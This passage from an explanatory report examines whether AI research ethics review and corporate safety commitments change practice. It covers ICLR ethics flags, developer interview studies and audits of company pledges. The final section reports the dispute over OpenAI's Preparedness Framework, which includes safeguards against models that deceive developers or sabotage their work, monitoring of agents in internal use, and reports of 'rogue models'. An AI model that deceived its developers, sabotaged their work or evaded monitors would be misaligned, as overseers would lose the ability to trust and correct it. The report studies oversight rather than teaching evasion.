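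The panel's written comments are better evidence of what it contributed, because they show its judgement. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised an ethical issue that the researchers had missed or left out.

Researchers who have to list the risks of their work without help from other disciplines may miss the broader ones. Prunkl and colleagues describe an earlier British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to submit a risk register with a grant application. Very few discussed environmental effects, and none discussed future effects on society. Most kept to minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who looked further ahead had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

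By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation. Panellists and researchers had identified bias as a risk in 80 per cent of HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. The letter describes one team that planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals and realised, while writing its statement, that the tool could also help someone design poisons. The panel thought the team's first safeguards were too weak. The researchers consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for more advice. This led the ESR to develop a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

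That case is encouraging, but the letter contains no new measurement of how often projects change. Four years after the review began, the main evidence of its effect was still the first-year survey and interviews.

### Impact statements and ethics review at NeurIPS

Conferences review far more AI research than Stanford does, but at a much later stage. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including its possible harms. If a paper was very theoretical, its authors could write that the requirement did not apply. A paper could not be rejected solely for a poor statement, but reviewers could flag it for ethical concerns. The organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers.

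NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions that year, and only 13 reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data sets. An author can revise a statement quickly without changing the research, but removing a data set may mean repeating the experiments.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist. It again accepted several papers conditionally but rejected only one on ethical grounds. Conditional acceptance is probably a conference's best tool, because authors know exactly what they must do and lose the publication if they don't do it.

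Even rejecting a paper cannot undo harm the research has already done. In 2015 the networking conference ACM SIGCOMM considered a paper on internet censorship. The researchers had used thousands of people's browsers, without their knowledge or consent, to test whether websites were accessible. After a long debate, the organisers published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical controversy. By then, the people whose browsers had contacted banned websites had already faced whatever risk there was.

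Some conferences have since become stricter. USENIX Security warns that it may reject a paper that neglects possible harms, even if the science is good or an IRB has approved the study. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) recommends a separate ethics committee for flagged papers and asks conferences to publish the number and results of their ethics reviews. Authors may also need fuller feedback. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of security and privacy conferences, some researchers, especially junior ones, said they had received no feedback on their ethical considerations.

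### What authors change after an ethics flag

Until recently, nobody had tracked what happened to papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) does so at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

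Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with at least one ethics flag. The yearly number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched a large index of academic work for later versions of these papers, allowing for new titles and co-authors, and checked the 601 most promising matches by hand. They confirmed 446 as resubmissions of the same project.

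For each paper, they found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted changes to methods, such as the data, model or experiments, and changes to procedures, such as consent, oversight or access to the data. They classed a change as rhetorical if it only added a discussion of harms or toned down a claim.

| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
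| --- | --- | --- |
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 76 substantive changes included removing information that identified people, adding safety evaluations and getting approval from an IRB. In the other 370 cases, the flagged methods and procedures did not change.

To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the full review history of 25 cases. At ICLR, authors can reply to reviewers in a written rebuttal, and the reviewers can then raise their scores. Authors often responded at length to ethical criticism in these rebuttals and conceded some of it. After a rejection, some of those concessions disappeared from the next version. For instance, an author could agree with a reviewer that a data set should not contain names, then submit the paper elsewhere with the names still in it.

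The incentives help explain this. A concession may win a higher score during review, but once ICLR has rejected the paper, the reviewer has no more influence over it, and the next conference's reviewers may not notice the problem. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised it. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a higher score than the others did, so ethics is unlikely to have been the main reason for its rejection.

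Three authors agreed to interviews. One thought reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another described peer review as "really about an editorial process". The third compared peer review to a coin flip. This author had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

The 25 cases can't show how often authors drop their concessions, because Nishi and colleagues chose them for variety, and three interviews out of 25 invitations are weak evidence about researchers in general. The 17 per cent figure rests on much more data, but it is an imprecise measure of the flags' influence. Some of the 76 teams might have made the same changes anyway, and the study had no comparison group of similar papers without flags. Some of the other 370 may have had nothing to fix. In six of the 25 cases, the practice that seemed to answer the reviewer's concern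 was in place before the flag. If a reviewer complained only that a paper didn't discuss misuse, adding a paragraph on misuse was the right response.

The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted. Researchers whose papers were accepted may have kept their promises more often, because they still wanted the conference to publish their work.

### Papers that disappeared after a flag

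Nishi and colleagues could not confirm a later version for 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers, which is the biggest uncertainty in their study. Some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag. That would be the largest effect a review could have, and the study could not have detected it.

Suppose that a share *s* of the untraced papers disappeared for this reason, and that the authors of the rest made substantive changes at the same rate as the authors of the traced papers. Then the share of all 1,857 projects that the authors either changed or dropped is

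$$\frac{76 + 1411s + 0.17 \times 1411(1-s)}{1857} \approx 0.17 + 0.63s.$$

The last column of the table makes the more pessimistic assumption that the other untraced projects did not change at all.

| Untraced papers dropped because of the flag | Number of papers | Projects changed or dropped, if the rest resemble the traced papers | Projects changed or dropped, if the rest did not change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
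| 0% | 0 | 17% | 4% |
| 5% | 71 | 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 141 | 23% | 12% |
| 20% | 282 | 30% | 19% |
| 50% | 706 | 49% | 42% |

Flags could have changed or ended most of these projects only if authors abandoned at least 52 per cent of the untraced papers, or about 740 projects, because of a flag. This is hard to believe, since usually only one reviewer raised the concern and authors often disputed it. A few per cent seems more likely, which would mean that flags changed or ended around a fifth of all the projects on the more generous assumption.

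A paper may also disappear for more ordinary reasons. Its authors may have given up after poor technical reviews, or be waiting to hear from another conference. About 44 per cent of the flagged papers came from the 2026 round, which left their authors only months to publish a new version. The search may also have missed some of the most heavily revised projects, because it ranked candidates partly by how closely their titles and abstracts matched the originals. Such misses would make 17 per cent an underestimate even if no project had been abandoned.

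This calculation would count a flag as having an effect whether it stopped a dangerous project or mistakenly scared a student away from useful research, so an abandoned project isn't always a success for ethics review.

### When to review, and what to withhold

Early review makes problems easier to fix. A team that has not yet collected its data can add a consent form or choose a different source with little effort, whereas a team with a finished paper may have to repeat a year's work. Nishi and colleagues therefore suggest that conferences require an ethics submission before the full paper.

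The figures from Stanford and ICLR seem to support the idea that early ethics review is more likely than late review to change a project, but they can't prove it. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed at Stanford reported a concrete change to their own projects, while outsiders found one in 17 per cent of the ICLR resubmissions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. To test the idea, researchers would need to assign similar projects to early or late review and have someone inspect the results without knowing when each project was reviewed.

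Early reviewers also have less information. The Zurich committee saw a plan seven months before the first comment appeared, and researchers in the internet measurement study noted that they may need approval before they know what problems their data will raise. A single early review is therefore not enough for projects that are likely to change. The ESR's organisers planned to ask researchers for an update in their annual grant reports, and these updates could reveal such changes if later payments depended on them.

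The timing of a review matters less if the reviewers have nothing to withhold. The Zurich committee gave sensible advice, but the researchers were free to ignore it. ICLR's reviewers can reject a paper, but they then lose their influence over it because the authors can submit it to another conference. The ESR has more leverage because researchers want the funding at stake and can't easily get it elsewhere. Even so, every project in the first year won its support, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several.

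Some of the Stanford researchers, mainly engineers, worried that giving the panel a veto would block research on important but uncomfortable questions. A medical researcher argued that a panel that takes none of the blame when an approved project causes harm should not have much authority over funding. These objections to a veto are reasonable when the harms are speculative, but weaker when a team refuses to say how it will deal with a risk it has identified itself. Several interviewees thought the panel should reject proposals only from researchers who would not engage with it.

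Nishi and colleagues' main proposal would give conferences more lasting influence. When resubmitting a paper, authors would have to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would reassess the issue. Authors would have to explain even a mistaken flag, but it would not bind the next conference. Concessions made in a rebuttal would also be less likely to be forgotten.

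A company that doesn't publish its research doesn't need a grant or a conference, but it must release its product. An ethics panel therefore has leverage over such a company only if it can delay or stop a release. China's mandatory committees formally have that power, but some panels inside companies do not.

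## Surveys and interviews: what developers say happens at work

Companies rarely publish their internal reviews, so researchers mostly have to ask staff what happens to ethical concerns at work. Many developers say they noticed a problem but could not get anyone to fix it. But many developers in the same body of research did not know what they should do, so the evidence doesn't support some researchers' conclusion that training individuals is irrelevant.

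### A review of 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were by far the most common method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants. Researchers ran surveys in 28 studies and workshops in 26, and only two studies included a controlled experiment. The review therefore mainly records what practitioners say about their own work.

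Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published studies that met the review's criteria. Microsoft sells AI and makes one of the fairness toolkits that the review discusses, so these authors have some interest in showing progress, although the review also reports plenty of failure.

Progress is clearest in testing for bias. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers thought fairness had nothing to do with their work. Those who tested for it usually did so on their own initiative or after a public complaint, and some discovered biases "by happenstance". From 2023, more practitioners described routine fairness tests and specialised jobs in responsible AI. Documentation also became more standard, and some companies now count it towards employees' performance targets.

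Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, and the companies that let researchers in during 2024 may not resemble those studied in 2019. One study in the review avoids this problem. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

Data on job types are less encouraging. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig found that ethics-focused posts, such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor, fell from 58 per cent of responsible-technology jobs in 2021 to 8 per cent in 2025, while jobs in compliance grew. The falling share doesn't show how many ethicists lost their jobs. This finding and the more positive account above could both be true if companies are hiring more specialists, but mainly to satisfy regulators.

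### Problems that have not gone away

More than 120 of the 161 studies report that practitioners lack knowledge or training, including some whose job is responsible AI. In one study, developers tried to remove sex bias from a model by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other data, such as a person's occupation. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

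More than 120 studies also report that companies give responsible AI work a low priority. Teams are short of staff and time, and managers object when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Startups have the most trouble, since many are struggling to survive and have no dedicated team.

A third complaint, found in more than 100 studies, is that the available tools and guidelines don't fit the work. Most fairness toolkits test a finished model's output, although a team may have created the problem months earlier when it chose the data. Toolkits designed for models that sort people into categories also do little to help check whether a chatbot manipulates its users.

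These totals show how often researchers recorded a problem, not what share of companies have it. They also provide little evidence about the companies that build the most capable models. Most of the studies concerned older predictive systems, and Deng and colleagues say research is still needed at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Only nine studies included participants from Asia.

### What engineers do with a concern

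In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on, and what they did next. They surveyed 115 people in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. The survey did not define "ethical". The most common concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

What happened after someone raised a concern depended heavily on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer reported a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes. Nobody at the company wanted unsafe cranes, and there had been several well-known crane accidents, so the company investigated at once and found a data-entry mistake.

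The same engineer also objected to a feature that rounded the coordinates of properties, because it could wrongly deny people flood insurance. The engineer proposed a third answer, "maybe", for properties close to a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client said she didn't care. A manager then threatened to fire the engineer, who resigned.

An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising a concern at all, since the objection was to payday lending.

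Some engineers got their way by giving practical reasons instead of ethical ones. A machine learning researcher worried that a system for identifying faces in a crowd would be used for surveillance. The researcher told management that the team was too small for such a hard project and suggested a system that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, and management agreed. Others refused outright. One told a manager that they would rather be fired than release a rushed update to hospital software, and management reconsidered whether the update was needed.

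Resigning or refusing work had mixed results. One contract worker resigned and heard that the client then cancelled the project. Another respondent turned down a contract, but said the company hired someone else. This respondent wondered whether it would have been better to accept the work and do it badly.

### How a concern gets lost

The interviews are detailed enough to trace a concern through a company and show where it can be dropped. Griffin, Green and Welie (2024), in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, interviewed 40 AI developers worldwide in 2022 about the ethical problems they met and where they looked for help. One had worked on a model that decided how much credit a bank should offer people with no credit history. The data showed that it lent much less to women than to men. The developer told a manager, who replied, "Ah, it is what it is."

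Another interviewee said that raising an ethical question is very hard without proof, and that proof is very hard to get without data the company restricts. A developer who suspects a bias but can't measure it can therefore offer only an opinion.

The next difficulty is finding someone with the authority to act. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people about what got in the way of responsible AI work. Most of them did this work at technology companies or had done so in the past. Their colleagues were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help. But product managers controlled the time and money, and the ethics staff could not require a change before launch, so they had to persuade one team at a time. The paper also cites a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

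Deadlines make it harder for ethics staff to persuade product teams. Teams often consulted them only after training a model, shortly before its release. By then, the company had already set the launch date, often with investors in mind, and correcting a biased credit model might mean collecting and labelling new data and retraining the model. One interviewee described the typical response as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Early consultations went better because the team could still change direction without redoing much work.

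A manager could postpone the launch, but would be judged worse for it. Companies judge teams on figures such as revenue or monthly users, and employees' promotions depend on improving them. A month's delay shows up in those figures immediately, but the benefit to the women who would have received fairer loans does not show up. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement said that to restrict a harmful feature, his team had to prove that leaving it alone would lose the company more money. He never saw anyone do so.

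Several of the ethics workers were trying to define a target for fairness. Engineers wanted to know whether the threshold was 80 or 85 per cent, but often there was no answer in either the law or the research.

Responsibility is also divided. In the credit example, one group may have supplied the data, another trained the model and a third designed the application form, while the bank set the lending policy. Each can reasonably say that the decision was somebody else's. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, lists four common barriers: this modular way of working, the belief that technology is neutral, lack of power to act, and organisational culture. The work is now often divided between companies too. A firm that builds an application on another company's model may hold the data that would reveal a bias but be unable to change the model.

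Frequent reorganisations disrupt the arrangements people make to work around these problems. The same intern had three managers in three months. An ethics worker who has spent half a year winning a product manager's trust may have to start again with someone new.

People can take each of these steps without wanting a biased product. The manager meets the deadline, the engineer improves the figure the company measures, and the bank gets its model on time.

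### The personal cost of persisting

A developer whose concern is not acted on can drop it, take it to someone more senior or leave. Of the four people in Griffin and colleagues' study who knew what was right but could not do it, three left their team or company. One of the four said the discussion at work had turned from doing the right thing to how to "make this look good on paper and still release it on time". The same developer feared being sued for talking to a journalist, and feared ridicule or dismissal for going to senior managers.

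Ali and colleagues found that when a company has no formal process for stopping a launch, any employee who speaks up bears the risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become its whistleblower and to have no protection. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also often the most committed to the work.

How much risk people can bear depends on their circumstances. Engineers told Widder and colleagues that savings, an inheritance or having no children had made it easier to object. Immigrants whose visas depend on their jobs have much less freedom to object, because they may have to leave the country if they can't quickly find another job. Hostile managers discouraged people from speaking, and some engineers were also reluctant to upset a boss they liked.

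Employees may also believe that people far senior to them make the important decisions. For *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) surveyed 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024 about technology's effects on democracy. In the survey, 81 per cent said the chief executive's or founder's personal beliefs influenced their products "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

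In the same survey, 74 per cent said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", and more than half had regretted the social impact of a project, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). The first figure does not show that most would build something harmful, because the wording could cover an age check or a tool for banning abusive users as well as mass surveillance. It also measures intention, like the answers in a vignette experiment.

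### Whether training individuals is pointless

The most direct criticism of training comes from interviews by Alessia Vlasceanu, a doctoral researcher in Manchester, with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers could readily name risks, such as unfair automated decisions, and safeguards they wanted to add, but they lacked the authority, time and incentive to add them. The study calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Vlasceanu concluded that "training the individual engineer harder is not going to make the difference". The university's announcement doesn't give the number of interviewees, and a larger survey is planned.

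The diagnosis agrees with the other interview studies, but the conclusion about training doesn't follow from it. People can tell an interviewer only about the risks they have noticed. If engineers have never realised that a model treats women differently, they won't mention it when asked about past concerns. Interviews like these therefore tend to make engineers look aware of the problems, however many they miss.

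*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), which draws on the same 40 interviews as Griffin and colleagues' paper, found that developers often do not realise how many ethical decisions they make. The data scientist quoted earlier, who insisted that a project raised no responsible AI concerns, would have had no concerns to report to Vlasceanu.

Many developers are also unsure what to do about the problems they do notice. Of Griffin and colleagues' 40 interviewees, 27 had been uncertain of the ethical course at some point in the previous five years, while only four had known the right course and been unable to take it. Fifteen had gone or would go to colleagues for help, and 11 to a manager. Nine said there was nowhere to go, and no one mentioned a code of ethics.

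Eleven of the 40 had received no ethics training. Sixteen had received some at work, but it covered only research integrity, data security and privacy, which would not help much with the credit model. All 38 who were asked thought developers should be exposed to ethics training, but they generally wanted it built into their daily work rather than taught as a separate course.

In *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in 2024 about how familiar they were with ethical principles and how they applied them. Of these, 307 had experience developing AI. Managers and the analysts who write a system's requirements generally reported more familiarity than others, but familiarity varied more among people in the same role than between roles. The best predictor of familiarity was knowing about government initiatives, especially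 the EU's AI Act. Laws may teach people about ethics, or people who read about one may also read about the other.

A simple calculation shows how training and authority depend on each other. For a product to improve, somebody has to notice the problem, raise it and get it fixed:

$$P(\text{improvement}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{raise} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{fix} \mid \text{raise}).$$

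In an invented example, a company's products have 200 ethical problems. Developers notice 40 per cent of them and raise half of those, and managers agree to fix a quarter of the problems they hear about. The table shows the effect of training that increases the share noticed to 60 per cent, and of a new rule that leads managers to fix three-quarters of the problems raised.

| | Noticed | Raised | Fixed |
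| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| Training only | 120 | 60 | 15 |
| New rule only | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Both | 120 | 60 | 45 |

Training adds five fixes at the company that ignores most concerns and 15 at the company that acts on most of them. It would be pointless only if managers never fixed anything, and in the crane and hospital cases they sometimes did. The gain could be smaller than these figures, since the extra problems trained people notice may be harder to fix, or the company may have time for only a few. The adviser exam also fits the pattern of training achieving less at worse companies, since it made little or no difference at firms where misconduct was common.

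Training can also address the later steps. Widder and colleagues cite an analysis in which fewer than a quarter of technology ethics courses covered subjects such as capitalism, financial models and pricing, which help determine whether a company will fix a problem. They suggest teaching students how to argue for a change in terms an employer cares about, how to find allies, and how to choose an employer. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues had learned to avoid the words "fairness" and "ethics" with product teams and to offer help in making "a better product" instead. Managers also need training, because they decide what happens to the concerns they hear.

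Laws and customers can change incentives that training does not. According to Deng and colleagues, staff often win support for responsible AI work by citing a legal requirement or a customer request. Even the prospect of a law has led companies to hire people and write policies. But the work can then turn into form-filling, which Vlasceanu's study calls "compliance theatre".

### What volunteers' answers cannot show

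All of these studies relied on people who agreed to take part, and the way researchers found them affects the results.

| Study | Participants | How researchers found them | Who is probably missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widder and colleagues | 115 surveyed, 21 of them interviewed | Social media, programming forums, a meetup | Engineers with no ethical concerns |
| Griffin and colleagues | 40 | LinkedIn | Developers who don't want to discuss ethics |
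| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Direct messages and referrals, to more than 150 people | Staff bound by confidentiality agreements |
| Baldwin and colleagues | 414 | A paid survey platform and online forums | People who don't take online surveys |
| Miklian and Hoelscher | 421 | A smartphone survey | Developers outside the Bay Area |

Widder and colleagues warn that their results cannot show how common any concern is. Someone who resigned in anger has more reason to answer such a survey than someone whose manager fixed the problem quickly. The bias could also run the other way, since employees with the most serious concerns may be the most afraid to talk.

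Fear may also distort the answers of people who take part. In Miklian and Hoelscher's survey, 38 per cent of developers at small startups thought their product was doing society more harm than good, compared with 11 per cent at large firms. This may be because startups have weaker safeguards, or because employees of large firms are more careful about what they admit.

People in different positions also give different accounts. Engineers tend to say they care about ethics and that management stands in the way. The managers in Baldwin and colleagues' survey say they set ethical guidelines and arrange training for their staff. A director whom Ali and colleagues interviewed said ethical problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised racial bias in its algorithms. Each group has a reason to place the fault elsewhere. The researchers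 generally heard only one side of each dispute, and usually could not check whether a concern was justified or whether the company quietly dealt with it later.

None of these interview studies and surveys compared trained and untrained developers who faced the same deadlines and managers, so they can't measure what training adds. It would help if companies logged ethical concerns the way software teams already log bugs, tracking each one until somebody fixes it or decides not to. They could then see how many concerns led to a change, how long that took, and whether teams with more training raised concerns that others had missed.

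## Audits that compare company promises with the public record

Auditors look for published evidence that named companies have kept their public promises. This avoids two problems with interview studies, which rarely name the companies involved and rely on statements that outsiders can seldom check. Auditors have found such evidence for only about half of what AI companies promised the White House in 2023. Leading companies have since weakened their most demanding promise, to stop developing a model if they could not make it safe.

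### Turning promises into scores

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. The commitments were often vague and did not define success, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording.

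For example, the companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to four other aims, such as protecting children. The researchers turned four of the five aims into indicators. To pass the trust and safety indicator, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and the chatbot company Inflection passed. Adobe described an AI ethics team and some of its work, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the team had any power.

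Wang and colleagues searched for documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to find any they had missed. They ignored leaks and news reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents contained enough evidence and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

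The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent. About half of the final scores were 1, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The agreement was only moderate, so a gap of a few points between two companies means little.

Scores averaged 53 per cent and ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

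The seven companies that signed first also did better than the eight that signed two months later, averaging 69 per cent against 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for what the first group already did. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company would have done anyway. For instance, all 16 companies passed the indicator on reporting what their models can do, and such reports also help advertise the models.

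Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. In the paper's detailed table, the average score was 23 per cent and ten companies scored zero. The abstract gives 17 per cent and 11 zeros, which would match the table if Palantir had scored zero instead of full marks. The commitment made little sense for some of the companies because they mostly do not develop their own models.

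Companies scored highest, averaging 92 per cent, on marking AI-generated images and audio so that people can identify them. Half of the companies made no such content and got full marks by default. A text-only company could get four points this way, a fifth for joining a government consortium and a sixth for describing its model. It would score 20 per cent overall, more than Apple, which makes image models and earned none of the four points.

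### Why silence scores the same as a breach

The companies also promised to set up "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a system for catching employees who might steal or leak a model. Anthropic scored 1 because its safety policy indicated it had one. Adobe scored 0, with the explanation "No relevant evidence found". The table shows why neither score proves whether the company kept its promise.

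| What the company does | What it publishes | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs an effective programme | A description of it | 1 |
| Runs an ineffective programme | A description of it | 1 |
| Runs an effective programme | Nothing | 0 |
| Has no programme | Nothing | 0 |

If no company invents a programme, the share that passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{has a programme}) \times P(\text{publishes} \mid \text{has a programme}).$$

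Two of the 16 companies (12.5 per cent) passed by publicly describing a programme. Any number of the other 14 could have had one without disclosing it.

OpenAI was among the companies that scored 0. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, lists "Insider-Risk programs" among the company's security measures. OpenAI may have set up these programs after the audit or had them all along.

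Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have kept the others without saying so, and that too much detail about security would help a thief. But they argue that at least one company had published evidence for each of the indicators on model weights, so the rest could probably say more without harming themselves.

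The scoring could also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other actions worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting images of abuse.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Institute staff collected documents, news reports and test results, and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average across the six areas, on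 the American scale where an A is worth 4.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Governance and accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

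OpenAI's score is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, though the index's text gives it a C+ in one place. The governance grade covers a company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers.

Disclosing little lowers a company's grade here too. Some graders found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three got an F. The Future of Life Institute says it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true. It does not grade the protection of model weights because companies disclose so little about it.

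The index and the White House audit rank the same four companies in nearly the same order. Their agreement only weakly confirms the rankings, because both give higher scores to companies that publish a lot.

The institute also campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, which is its stated goal. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. One of the six areas, "existential safety", covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company will lose marks for saying that it considers these risks remote.

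A panel assigns the grades, but the institute chose the panel and the indicators. One grader, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of not following its own rules. This doesn't make the factual findings wrong, and readers can check most of them against the sources in the index's appendix. The grades depend more on the graders' views.

The index's most important finding is that the companies with the best grades (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One grader thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

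### Rules read narrowly

More detailed audits examine a single release. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether companies follow their frontier safety frameworks, which are now legally binding on large developers in California. Companies usually reply that the rule did not apply, so these disputes are mostly about wording.

The best-documented case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company guards against "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

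The Midas Project argued that a High rating required safeguards against misalignment, in case a model deceives its developers or sabotages their work, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company said it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI said these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from its tests and its internal safety advisers' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

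OpenAI's own documents partly support the critics. In its system card, OpenAI concedes that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High cybersecurity rating requires the safeguards for internal use. At least one outside reader had understood it that way ten months earlier. The April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards, qualified with "probably", among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating when a company uses a model internally on a large scale. That summary did not mention autonomy as a condition.

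OpenAI's narrower reading also made the rule hard to apply, because the safeguards then depended on long-range autonomy, which the company could not reliably measure. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes, such as a test of how well models work at a computer's command line. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy as one of the "Research Categories" for which OpenAI was still developing tests.

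In its favour, OpenAI raised the ambiguity itself on the day of the release. It had also been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months and believed this one had a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring took place after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledges in the card that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal use.

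The critics have the better argument about what the framework said. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Whether OpenAI broke the law is a separate question, and California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by clarifying its rule before the release, as the law allows.

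A similar argument followed in July 2026 about "Critical", the framework's highest level, which requires certain safeguards before development can continue. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said an OpenAI model in internal use seemed to have reached that level in cybersecurity. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it planned to meet the Critical standard before going further.

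OpenAI has since described stronger monitoring for a later model, Astra, than the after-the-fact checks on GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI says that it monitors all use of Astra as an agent, including during training, and that the monitors can trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity. Public criticism may have contributed to the change, but so may the greater danger from a more capable model.

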